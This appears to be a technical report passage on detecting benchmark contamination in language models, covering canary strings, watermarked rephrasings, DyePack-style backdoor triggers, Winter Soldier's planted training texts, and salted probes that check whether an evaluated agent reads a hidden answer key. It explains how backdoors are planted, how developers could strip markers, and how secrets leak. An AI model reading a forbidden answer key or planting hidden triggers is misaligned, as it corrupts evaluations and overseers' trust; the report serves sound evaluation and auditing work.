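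They first trained many small models on 100 million tokens of text. Adding the watermark to more documents lowered the models' loss on it, but the gain was slight beyond about 200 documents. After that point, making the watermark longer helped more. The loss is an average over the watermark's tokens, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, just as the mean of eighty dice varies less than the mean of ten. With a longer watermark, the losses on the random alternatives cluster more tightly, so the loss on the true one stands out more clearly.

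The lookalikes worked best when Wei and colleagues chose the substitutions separately for each word, which made them about as easy to detect as a random sequence of 20 characters. But unlike random sequences, the lookalikes interfered with one another. Most words have only a few possible spellings of this kind, so if many owners use the method, most of the spellings will appear somewhere in a model's training data and its loss on all of them will fall.

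Lookalikes are a poor choice for a benchmark because they can lower a model's score. Rastogi and colleagues found that they reduced the score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA from 68.9% to 44.3%.

Wei and colleagues also studied a natural experiment in BLOOM-176B, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. That data contains many hashes, which are random-looking strings of hexadecimal digits that software computes from files. For each of the most common hashes in posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they compared BLOOM's loss on the hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data were reliably detectable. For some 128-digit hashes, 12 occurrences were enough to put the loss more than ten standard deviations below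 the average for the random strings. Hashes with 32 digits needed more than 100 occurrences to show as large a gap.

The figure of 90 rests on a threshold of two standard deviations, which Wei and colleagues equate with a false positive rate under 5%. That threshold is too lax for a public accusation. They also counted occurrences rather than documents. Two long hashes that occurred many times were hard to detect, and most of their occurrences were in a single document. A canary that a benchmark repeats on every line of one file may therefore be much harder to detect than the same canary in hundreds of files.

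BLOOM was trained on about 341 billion tokens, far fewer than developers use today. If only the string's share of the data mattered, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2,600 occurrences. It would probably need fewer, because larger models memorise more readily. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, more training data weakened the watermark in a model with 70 million parameters but had almost no effect in one with 410 million.

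Detection also depends on the choice of string. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on text with planted canaries. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 4.2% of canaries made from randomly chosen tokens and 49.6% of canaries they had designed to be easy to memorise, which used tokens that were rare in the data or improbable under the model. A benchmark maker could draw the string at random from a list of rare tokens and keep the bound, as long as the alternatives came from the same list. The set X would be smaller, so the string would have to contain several such tokens.

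Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the result for one canary can depend on the other canaries in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on emails containing secret four-digit codes. Codes that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but showed no memorisation when every code appeared twice. A detection rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the next. This doesn't affect the false positive rate, since the bound concerns models that never saw the string.

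They also found that repetition was not enough for a model to memorise a code that appeared in both its input and the reply it was learning to write. The model learned to copy the code instead, and could hardly recall it later without the input. Their experiments included models of up to 20 billion parameters but covered only fine-tuning, where developers typically train the model to predict the reply and not the input. If a developer fine-tunes a model on benchmark questions in this way, a canary in the question may leave little trace even though the model has learned the answers.

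### The order of the items

Even if a benchmark has no planted string, the order of its items may be random. Five questions can be ordered in 120 ways. If the benchmark's makers shuffled them before publication, a clean model has at most a 1 in 120 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order.

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Oren, Meister and colleagues built a test on this. They join the items into one long text in the published order, compute its log probability, and do the same for many random shuffles. They then calculate the p-value with the same formula as before, using shuffles in place of random strings.

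Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, so the paper also presents a faster version, which divides the test into blocks of neighbouring items (50 blocks in the main experiments). For each block, it takes the log probability of the published order and subtracts the average over about 50 shuffles of that block. In a clean model these differences should average zero. A t-test, which checks whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, turns them into a p-value. The guarantee is now approximate, but the number of shuffles no longer limits how small the p-value can be.

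Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. They could not detect the three test sets that appeared only once (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48). Every test set that appeared at least ten times gave a p-value below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, a test set had to appear about four times to be detected reliably.

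They then examined four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little sign that whole test sets had entered the training data. The one clear exception among the individual benchmarks was the science quiz ARC-Easy on Mistral-7B, with a p-value of 0.001. They were right to be cautious about this result, because they had run 28 statistical tests on these models, separately from those on MMLU, a large collection of subject exams. Even if none of the models had trained on the test sets, the chance of at least one p-value that low would have been nearly 3%.

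The test's weak point is its assumption that the published order was random. Many files have numbered questions or keep related questions together, and any competent model will assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the exams in MMLU were ordered in this way. As a control, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and it gave no false alarms on the benchmarks they report. They ask benchmark makers to shuffle their items and say publicly that they have done so, which takes little effort.

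The test also detects only copies that keep the items in their original order. It misses a benchmark whose questions reached the training data one at a time through blog posts, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the file. Rastogi and colleagues add that the model can learn the order only if it processed many items together in one stretch of text during training.

### Watermarked rephrasings

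The wording of the questions can be the random element instead of a secret string. For example, there are many ways to ask when a tank will be down to 100 litres. If a benchmark's makers write several versions of a question, publish one at random and keep the rest private, a model trained on the published version should have a lower loss on it than on the private ones.

In STAMP, a method from Rastogi and colleagues, a language model rephrases every question several times, each time with a different watermark. This watermarking technique differs from Wei and colleagues' data watermark. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens anew at each step, and the rephrasing model is made to slightly favour green ones. Each key leaves its own pattern of word choices, which readers don't notice. To test a suspect model, the evaluator takes its perplexity on the public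 version of each question, subtracts its average perplexity on the private versions, and applies a t-test to the differences. Comparing versions of the same question controls for some questions being harder to predict than others.

The private versions have to come from the same process as the public one. Earlier researchers compared questions written by people with a language model's rephrasings of them. Rastogi and colleagues object that language models tend to favour text written by language models, so a model would score the two differently even if it had never seen the questions.

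Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by training Pythia 1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, on a further 6.7 billion tokens. This text included one copy of each of four benchmarks, each making up less than 0.001% of the total. The method detected all four, with p-values from 0.0007 to 0.0000066. Rephrasing without the watermark gave p-values between 0.0014 and 0.02. Oren and colleagues could not detect single copies, but this is not a fair comparison, because Rastogi and colleagues' model had already finished its main training before it was trained on the benchmarks.

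If there are five private versions and one random choice settles which version of the whole benchmark goes public, ranking alone cannot bound the false positive rate below one in six. The much smaller p-values depend on treating each question as separate evidence, which would be wrong if a clean model happened to assign higher probability to one key's word choices throughout. Rastogi and colleagues checked for this by applying the public key to benchmark questions that the contaminated model had not been trained on. The p-values were between 0.15 and 0.56, so there was no sign of such a preference in that model.

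The STAMP paper also argues that its method avoids the Harry Potter problem, because public discussion of a question would raise the probability a model assigns to the private versions as much as to the public one. This holds for discussion of the content, but not for quotations of the published wording, which favour only the public version. For a benchmark this is a minor worry, because a model that trained on quoted questions has seen test content anyway.

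*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of watermark but needs no private versions. For each new sequence of preceding tokens, the secret key marks a random half of the vocabulary as green. The test feeds the published questions to the suspect model, records its most likely next token at every position, and uses the key to count how many of those predictions are green. A clean model's predictions depend only on the preceding words, so half of them should be green. A model that has learned the watermarked wording will predict green tokens slightly more often.

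Even a tiny excess can be decisive. In one experiment, 53% of the suspect model's predictions were green, over about 47,000 positions. Chance alone would produce about 23,500 green predictions, with a standard deviation of 108. The actual count was about 24,900, some thirteen standard deviations higher.

Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, with different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks. They measured the rise in each model's score and the p-value of the test.

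| Copies in training | ARC-Easy: gain in points, p-value | ARC-Challenge: gain in points, p-value | MMLU (5,000 questions): gain in points, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.13 |
| 4 | 4.3, 0.001 | 3.1, 0.06 | 5.1, 0.000002 |
| 8 | 9.5, 0.000003 | 9.9, 0.00003 | 10.2, below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 18.2, below 10⁻¹² | 24.9, below 10⁻¹² | 23.5, below 10⁻¹² |

This is the most useful result of the group for judging whether to trust a score, because it relates detection to how much the score was inflated. The test detected every gain of about ten points with great confidence. At any usual threshold, it would have missed the three-point gain on ARC-Challenge, the smallest of the three benchmarks in tokens.

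Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model is clean. The share of flagged models that are clean also depends on how many of the screened models trained on the benchmark, as in the earlier example of 1,000 models.

The 8-billion-parameter model that Sander and colleagues used to rephrase benchmark questions spoiled some of them, especially in maths, although a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family rephrased some of these correctly. Questions in maths or code also leave little freedom of wording in which to hide a watermark. The method is meant to detect accidental contamination. A developer who wants to cheat can rephrase the questions again, or train the model only to produce the answers.

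### When the provider hides the probabilities

The tests by Wei, Oren, Rastogi and their colleagues require the probability that the model assigns to a text the evaluator chooses. Sander and colleagues' test requires the model's most likely next token at every position in a question. Anyone can get these from a model whose weights are public, but most closed models return only written replies.

Without probabilities, the evaluator cannot detect weak traces. The plumbing team's number, with its probability of one in a million, would rank at or near the top against 999 alternatives, but the team would have to ask about three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing it once in the model's replies.

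Panda and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can sometimes recover probabilities that an interface doesn't show directly. Whether this works depends on the interface, which the provider can change at any time.

The provider could also run the test itself without sharing the weights, as Sander and colleagues suggest for their own test. For a rank test, the plumbing team could send 1,000 strings without saying which is the real one, and receive 1,000 losses. To falsify the result, the provider would first have to identify the real string, for instance by searching its training data for all 1,000. The team would still have to trust that the losses came from the model on sale. It should also replace the string afterwards, since the provider would then have a copy.

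Access to the probabilities may not be enough to test a finished chat product, because developers train such models on human feedback after the main training. Wei and colleagues left open whether a watermark survives this further training. An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can instead put the random element into the answer key.

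## Planting random answers in a published test

Suppose the plumbing team's test is multiple choice, with ten options per question. Before publishing it, the team adds a question that ends with "Go with your gut feeling" and records a randomly chosen option, C, as the answer. Someone who works the question out will usually choose another option, but a model that trained on the file may have learned to choose C. This is a planted-answer item, a published test item whose makers chose the recorded answer at random, so that matching it suggests exposure. The evaluator needs only the model's answers to check for a match.

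A clean model may also pick C, so one such item proves little. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a test with an exact false positive rate by using several phrases, each with its own random answer. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money.

### Building the test and checking a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from doctored training data and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In DyePack, the trigger is a harmless phrase and the behaviour is a preference for one answer. The procedure runs as follows:

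1. The benchmark's makers choose B trigger phrases and decide which questions will carry each one.
2. They divide all possible answers into K classes. In a multiple-choice test, the options are the classes.
3. For each trigger, they draw one class at random, with equal chances and independently of the other triggers. This class is the trigger's target, and they record it as the answer to every question that carries the trigger.
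4. They shuffle these planted items in with the real ones and publish the test.
5. To check a model, they give it the planted questions and note which class it chooses most often for each trigger. If that class is the target, the trigger counts as a match.
6. They count the matches.

The model does not have to give the recorded answer every time, because only its most frequent answer counts. In one run, an exposed model gave the recorded answer to 77% of the planted items, and both of its triggers matched.

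The test's makers have to assign questions to triggers before they draw the targets. If the plumbing team drew C and then made the planted items less conspicuous by choosing questions whose right answer was already C, a clean model that knew about plumbing would match the target.

### How many matches a clean model gets

Let mᵢ be the class that a clean model chooses most often for trigger i, and tᵢ the target that the makers drew. As in the rank test, the draw is independent of a clean model, whatever the model's habits, so mᵢ is a fixed class as far as the draw is concerned. A uniform draw from K classes lands on any fixed class with probability 1/K, so

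P(tᵢ = mᵢ) = 1/K

The makers drew the targets independently, so the B triggers behave like B independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/K. The number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution:

number of matches ~ Binomial(B, 1/K)

The probability that a clean model gets at least τ matches is

P(matches ≥ τ) = Σ C(B, j) (1/K)ʲ (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ʲ, summed over j from τ to B

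where C(B, j) is the number of ways to pick j triggers out of B. With eight triggers and ten options, a clean model averages 0.8 matches. The chance of seven or more is

- exactly seven: 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷
- all eight: 0.1⁸ = 0.1 × 10⁻⁷

These add up to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 7.3 in ten million.

With a single trigger, the false positive rate can't fall below 1/K, or one in ten on a ten-option test. A model that always answers A when unsure will match whenever A is drawn. When Cheng and colleagues used one trigger on a ten-option test, two of their five clean models matched it.

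The probability of a false alarm refers to the random draw of the targets, which the makers carry out only once. If many clean models share a habit, such as favouring A, they will all match the same triggers. False alarms may therefore be very rare overall but affect several models at once when they occur.

If the makers flag models with at least seven matches and screen 1,000 clean models, they can expect 0.0007 false flags. Lowering the threshold to five raises the false positive rate to about 4.3 in 10,000 and the expected number of false flags to 0.43.

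### What exposed and clean models did

Cheng and colleagues first tried a single trigger on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model. The model gave the recorded answer to 9.2% of the planted items before it was fine-tuned on the test, and to 97.5% after one epoch (one pass through the file).

They then tested five open models of seven to eight billion parameters on three datasets. They used seven subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They also used 22 categories from Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, with seven answer classes. The third dataset, Alpaca, consists of open-ended instructions without answer options, so they defined ten classes by how a reply begins. Nine were set phrases such as "I love questions like this!", and the tenth covered every other opening.

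They replaced a tenth of the items in each dataset with planted ones, then fine-tuned every model on the result for one epoch. The table shows how many of the eight triggers matched, first for the exposed model and then for the clean one. The last column comes from a further experiment in which they mixed the MMLU-Pro questions with other data.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard | Alpaca | MMLU-Pro, diluted |
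|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 4, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7, 1 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 7, 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 8, 1 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 | 5, 0 |

No clean model matched more than one trigger, and most exposed models matched all eight. The weakest result is Llama-2's four matches on Alpaca. The paper's table gives a false positive rate of 5.02% for this result, but its formula gives 0.502%. Cheng and colleagues highlight a lower rate for Alpaca, 0.127%, from a version with six triggers in which Llama-2 also matched four. A benchmark maker couldn't choose between six and eight triggers after seeing the results, because the number is fixed once the test is public.

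The zeros for clean models on Alpaca probably arise because a clean model rarely opens a reply with one of the nine set phrases. Its most frequent class is therefore nearly always the tenth, and it can match only triggers whose target is that class. If the makers drew targets from the nine phrases alone, a clean model would have at most a one-in-nine chance of matching each trigger, and in practice would almost never match one.

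In the multiple-choice runs with eight triggers, exposure also raised scores on unaltered questions by about ten points or more. The smallest gain was for Llama-3.1 on MMLU-Pro, the only one of these runs in which a trigger failed to match. The experiments do not show whether the method would catch a model that had gained only two or three points.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 21 subsets of their MMLU-Pro questions and found that larger tests generally gave stronger evidence. Small tests mostly did better with fewer triggers, probably because each trigger then appears in more questions. With 80 planted items, eight triggers would appear in ten items each and two triggers in forty each, but two triggers can never bring the false positive rate below 1%.

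### Does this carry over to pretraining?

A model that trains only on the test, at the very end of its training, is easy to catch. Cheng and colleagues therefore diluted the test data in some runs, mixing 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with about 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard, for a total of 1.6 million tokens. The exposed models still matched between five and eight triggers. Gemma's five matches would be good evidence of contamination if it were the only model under suspicion, but rather weak evidence if it were one of 1,000 models screened.

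More than a fifth of the questions in that mixture still came from the test. In a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens, the mixture would make up about one six-millionth of the data. The model would also continue training after the test, first on more web text and then on the examples that turn it into a chat assistant. When fine-tuning covers only the replies, the model is trained only on the recorded answer, whereas in pretraining that answer is just a token or two at the end of a long question that the model is also trained on.

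Cheng and colleagues state that their method also detects exposure in pretraining, but they tested only fine-tuning, saying they lacked the computing power to train on 10 to 20 billion tokens. Their results apply most directly to a developer who lets a test slip into a fine-tuning set of a few million tokens. For pretraining, the binomial bound still limits the chance of falsely flagging a clean model, but these experiments don't measure the method's power.

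### A secret prompt that draws a secret response

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining with a different design in *Winter Soldier*. They drew a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to ten tokens, and made a model learn to answer the prompt with the response, although the pair never appeared in its training text.

The method uses the fact that each text a model trains on shifts its parameters slightly in some direction. Bouaziz and colleagues used their own model to calculate the direction in which the secret pair would shift the parameters. They then searched for 64 other texts that together would shift them in the same direction, and scattered copies of these texts through the training data. In the example they print, the planted text contains fragments of the secret response but not the complete pair.

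To check a model, the evaluator enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that position. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly drawn token is in a clean model's top 20 with probability 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,500. The number of hits is again binomial. With four secret responses of five tokens each, a clean model would get five hits out of twenty with a probability of about 2 in ten trillion.

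Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with planted text making up about 0.003% of the total. The test on the largest model gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Training on a further billion clean tokens did not reduce the hit rate at any size, though this training used text from the same source as the original data and was not chat training.

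In a side experiment relevant to dilution, they kept the amount of planted text constant while the rest of the training data grew from 5 to 20 billion tokens. The hit rate fell only from 25% to 20%. This suggests that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the data, which would help anyone who hides markers in a small test. But the experiment used a single secret, and another run with the same model size and share of planted text had a hit rate of 80%. The experiment also stopped at 20 billion tokens, which is 500 times less than 10 trillion.

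The design needs more access than DyePack because the evaluator has to see the model's top predictions, which only some closed models' interfaces have offered. The evaluator should also know how the developer's model splits text into tokens. When the model used a different tokenizer, 59% of the response tokens still appeared among its top predictions, but the exact false positive rate no longer applied.

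The method's biggest weakness is that the planted texts look like gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues ran them through an off-the-shelf quality filter from Nvidia, which classed every one as low quality. Developers who use such a filter for ordinary reasons could remove all the markers but leave the test questions in place.

### Invented facts

A marker that reads like normal prose is harder to filter out. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They had a language model list plausible values for each of four attributes, then picked one from each list at random. The pie became an Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about it. A model trained on those documents should answer that the pie comes from Argentina, while a model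 that wasn't would be right only by chance.

For models that expose their probabilities, Cui and colleagues compared the loss on the true fact with the loss on 1,000 versions with other randomly chosen attributes. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 100 million tokens and needed 256 documents to get a significant result at every document length they tried. The signal weakened as they increased the training data to a billion tokens.

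They also took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 documents about the pie. After fine-tuning it to answer trivia questions, they asked it for each of the pie's attributes 100 times, and it gave the right value 76.5% of the time on average. This test is more realistic than training a tiny model from scratch, but the documents came late in training and made up roughly half a percent of the added text.

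Cui and colleagues report that this accuracy was 15.78 standard deviations above what random combinations of attributes would give. The number of combinations doesn't support the p-value that a normal distribution would imply, which is far below one in a trillion. If each list had 50 entries, as their prompt requested, there were 50⁴ = 6.25 million possible pies. A clean model's favourite answers form one of these combinations, so a random draw has a 1.6 in ten million chance of matching them. That is still a very low false positive rate, close to that of DyePack with eight triggers.

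The documents passed two standard filters that remove duplicated text, because no two were alike. They also did not stand out from the training data when Cui and colleagues looked for unusually frequent or improbable sequences, a check that exposed both random strings and repeated passages. But every document has to name the pie, so a developer who learned the name could delete them all with a text search.

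Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, consider invented facts unsuitable for benchmarks because they distort the meaning of the text. A benchmark's makers could avoid this by putting the facts in separate documents next to the questions. But a model might then learn about Heritage Pie from a page that contained no questions, so its knowledge of the pie, like a recited canary string, would not prove that it had seen the questions.

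### Scoring, secrecy and removal

The recorded answers to planted items are mostly wrong, so evaluators have to leave these items out of the score. Suppose the plumbing test has 720 real questions and 80 planted ones. A perfect solver marked on the whole file would get the 720 right and match the recorded answers to about eight planted ones by luck, for a score of 91%. If the plumbing team runs every evaluation itself, it can drop the 80 items without revealing which they are. If other people run the test, the team must either accept scores that are too low or publish a list of the planted items, which developers could use to delete them.

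The targets cannot be secret, since a model can learn them only if they are in the published file. The check therefore has to run without web access, as with a canary string. The team has to hide which items are planted, but a determined developer could find them quite easily. Ten questions in the file would end with the same odd phrase and have C as the recorded answer. If the answers were ordinary and spread evenly over ten options, the chance of all ten agreeing would be one in a billion. The developer could also have a strong model solve the test and then inspect the items where it disagrees with the key.

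After deleting the 80 items, the developer could train on the other 720 and get an inflated score with no more matches than a clean model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some exposed models, but they argue that defences against backdoors make training more expensive and complex, which should deter cheats. This argument is unconvincing if a short script can find the planted items. The method is much better suited to accidental contamination, where nobody has looked through the file. A low match count therefore does not show that a model is clean, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) states the general rule that detection can establish a problem but cannot rule one out.

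Benchmark makers who don't want false answers in their files could instead use a method from Huang and colleagues, who pick 250 pairs of common words at random and have a language model edit the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To check a suspect model, they ask it 20,000 times to write a quiz question and test whether the chosen pairs occur together more often than other pairs. A clean model's output cannot depend on which pairs they picked, so the random draw again limits the false positive rate.

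After three epochs of fine-tuning on the edited questions, this test detected exposure in 58 of 60 runs at a false positive rate of 5%. The typical result was still significant for all four models when the questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, but only for the two larger models at 0.7%. Exposure during pretraining was not tested here either.

Every item can still count towards the score, and the edits changed models' accuracy by only about half a point on average. However, an AI judge found that 3% to 5% of the edited questions no longer had the same answer. Like DyePack, this method cannot help with benchmarks that are already public, because the makers have to add the marker before they publish the test.

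## Salted probes during a live evaluation

DyePack and the other methods above put a marker into a benchmark before publication, to expose models that later train on the file. An evaluator can also plant a marker just before a test, to find out whether hidden material reaches the model during the run. No model can have trained on a number that the evaluator randomly generated a minute ago, so if that number appears in the model's output and is too long to guess, the model got it during the run.

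The procedure below was put together for this report and is not a named standard. Its parts come mostly from privacy research, which tests whether language models reveal information they should not.

### A fresh salt for every run

Suppose the plumbing team now tests agents, which work in a folder of files with a set of tools. The team keeps the answer key in another folder, which the agent should not be able to open. To check that the key stays hidden, the team can do the following:

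1. Before each run, draw a new salt at random and log it somewhere the agent cannot reach.
2. Write the salt into the answer key, next to the answers.
3. Run the task and keep the whole record, including the model's replies, the commands it issued and whatever those commands returned.
4. Search the record for the salt.
5. Add control runs, in which the team draws and logs a salt but does not write it into the key, and search those records too.

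The salt has to be close to the answers because an agent may read only part of a file. If the team uses one salt for the answer key and another for the grading script, a match also shows which one leaked.

The search for the salt has to cover the tool records as well as the replies. An agent might search the whole disk for the word "litres" and get back a line of the answer key that includes the salt. It could then submit "30" without mentioning the salt. The tool record would still show that the answer reached the model, which is enough to make the result unreliable, whether or not the model used it.

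An evaluator can also put the salt in text that the model has to see but must not repeat, such as confidential instructions at the start of a conversation. If the model repeats the salt, it has disclosed its instructions, but this doesn't show that it had help with the test, because the evaluator gave it the text.

The salt has to change with every run, because a salt from an earlier run could have reached the model through its training data, a cache or notes that the agent saved. A canary string in training data, by contrast, has to stay the same so that developers can filter on it.

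### How often a salt matches by chance

If the salt is a four-digit code and an output contains one random four-digit number, the two match with probability 1/10,000. On average, 10,000 such outputs will therefore include one chance match. The probability of at least one match among them is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An agent's record contains far more numbers than that, such as years, line numbers and file sizes. If the evaluator draws the salt uniformly from K possible values, and the record of an agent that never saw it contains d different strings of the same form, then

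P(chance match) = d / K

As with the two-digit salts earlier, this holds whatever numbers the model and its tools tend to produce. If the record of a clean run has 500 different four-digit strings, there is a 5% chance that one of them matches the salt and the team wrongly flags the run. If the search also looks inside longer numbers, d rises quickly, since a ten-digit number contains seven four-digit strings.

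A 128-bit value, written as 32 hexadecimal digits, makes chance matches extremely unlikely. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such values, so even if every record contained a million different strings of this form, a billion runs would produce only about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ chance matches on average.

A long marker is harder for a model to learn in training, but this difficulty matters much less during a live test because the model only has to copy the string from its context. The evaluator might still want a short salt if it has to pass for something ordinary, such as an invoice number in a business file. In that case, the evaluator should count the possible matches in the record before treating one as evidence.

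### What the control runs are for

With a 128-bit salt, the control runs mainly test the evaluation team's own software. If a record contains a salt that the team never placed in the agent's environment, the team's software must have put it there. For example, a grading script might print the team's log into the same file as the agent's commands. The team can also search each record for the salts from every other run. A match would show that the runs share something they shouldn't, such as a cache.

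Control runs can also measure how much a system leaks. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a developer puts private examples into a model's prompt and adds a defence meant to stop the model from revealing them. Each run had a 50% chance of replacing one of the examples with a canary. An auditor who did not know whether this had happened sent the system a query designed to bring out the canary, then judged from the output whether it had been in the prompt. An auditor who learns nothing from the output will be right half the time.

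Choi and colleagues use the auditor's true positive rate (TPR), another name for statistical power, and false positive rate (FPR) to check claims of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much one record can affect a system's output. In its simplest form, changing one record can make any given output at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The two rates give a lower limit on ε:

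ε ≥ max { ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

If the auditor flags 90% of the runs with the canary and 10% of the runs without it, both terms equal ln 9, or about 2.2. A defence that claims an ε of 1 then looks faulty, although the auditor should first allow for sampling error. Choi and colleagues compared types of canary and query using 100 trials for each combination, about 50 of which would have lacked the canary. If an auditor raises no false alarms in 50 control runs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

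Drawing the salt at random is useful because it lets the evaluator calculate the false positive rate for an exact match. The arithmetic above gives a rate far below what 50 or even 50,000 control runs could establish. An evaluator who relies on a judgement about the output has no such formula and needs many more controls.

Some queries in *ContextLeak* contain the canary, so their results cannot be interpreted without a control. In the text-writing tasks, the model is supposed to repeat the canary if it has seen it among the private examples, but it could also copy it from the query. Only a difference between runs with the canary among the private examples and runs without it there would show a leak.

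Choi and colleagues found that random hexadecimal canaries worked consistently well with two of their query types, except that one of the two did poorly on a Llama model. For defences that add random noise, they examined intermediate output that an outside evaluator could not normally see. Their results therefore show what could leak in the worst case, not what a typical user could extract.

### Recall or copying

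Unlike a fresh salt, the answer to an ordinary benchmark question may have appeared in the agent's training data. An agent that answers "30" to the question about the draining tank may have worked it out, recalled it from training or read it in a leaked file. An evaluator can help to separate these explanations by changing only the answer in the file.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used such substitutions on the models they had fine-tuned on secret codes. They presented the text or image around a code in up to three versions: with the original code, with the code hidden, and with a different code.

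| Code in the context | Code in the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Copying or recall |
| Hidden | Original | Recall |
| Replaced | Replacement | Copying |
| Replaced | Original | Recall |

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on Banking77, a collection of questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each of which paired an invented customer name with a four-digit reference code that the model had to write in its reply. In some training runs, the customer's message also contained the code. When tested with a code in the message, models trained this way copied it every time, even when the researchers had replaced the original code with a different one.

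When the researchers hid the code, the same models showed almost no sign of having memorised it. After 64 appearances in training, the median exposure among all 10,000 four-digit codes was below 1.2, close to the value for a middle rank. But when the code had been missing from the customer's message in training, the model could produce it only by learning which name it belonged to. Median exposure in that case reached the maximum of 13.29 by the 16th appearance, meaning at least half of the codes ranked first.

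Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, gave a similar result with longer codes in screenshots. It copied the replacement code 91.2% of the time. The other 8.8% of responses are not necessarily recall, since a model can also misread a code in an image. With the code hidden, median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances in training.

Replacing the code shows that the models were copying. An auditor who tested them only with the original code in view would have seen perfect reproduction and might have reported memorisation.

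Some cases fall between copying and recall. In one variant, the screenshot showed a scrambled version of the code, and the model learned to reply with the unscrambled one. After four appearances, the hardest scrambling gave a median exposure of 8.76 with the code hidden, compared with a maximum of 14.29 for codes that were never visible in training. Such a model could give the right code by unscrambling the version shown, by remembering the original, or both. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test encoded secrets with substitutions too, and see whether the output changes with the input.

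The plumbing team can apply the same idea to its hidden answer key. For one run, it changes the recorded answer to the tank question from 30 to a random wrong number, say 4,183, and grades the run against a correct copy kept elsewhere. If the agent answers 4,183, it has almost certainly read the altered key. If it answers 30, it may have solved the problem or recalled the answer, but it may also have read the key and rejected the number as implausible, so the team would still have to check the tool record for a leak.

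### Encoded secrets and untried prompts

An exact search misses a salt that the model reformats or encodes. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) used a somewhat broader rule. They trained open models on invented 16-character secrets and then, in most cases, trained them to refuse requests for the secrets. Their check removes everything except letters and digits from the output and then looks for the secret, so spaces or hyphens cannot hide it. It also decodes suitable parts of the output once from base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. As they point out, such a check covers only the indirect forms that its decoder can recover, so this one misses any other encoding.

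Broader matching also produces more chance matches if the salt is short. Reading each record in ten different ways can increase the number of candidate strings tenfold, which would raise the 5% in the four-digit example to as much as 50%. A long salt allows looser matching. For example, the team could flag any 12 consecutive digits of its 32-digit salt to catch partial echoes. A record with a million different 12-digit hexadecimal strings would then have less than a one in ten million chance of causing a false alarm.

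A search can also fail because the evaluator did not try the prompt that would have brought out the secret. Feng and Stiller measured this by running all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on each of 48 pairings of a secret with a fine-tuned model. In 30 of these pairings, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. They then calculated what an auditor would have missed by trying only some of the prompts. If w of N prompts reveal the secret and the auditor picks B at random,

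P(miss) = C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C counts combinations, as in the DyePack formula. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts would on average have missed every leak in 41.06% of the 30 leaking pairings. Most of these misses came from 13 pairings in which seven prompts or fewer revealed the secret. When only one prompt does so, the auditor has to try 3,892 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

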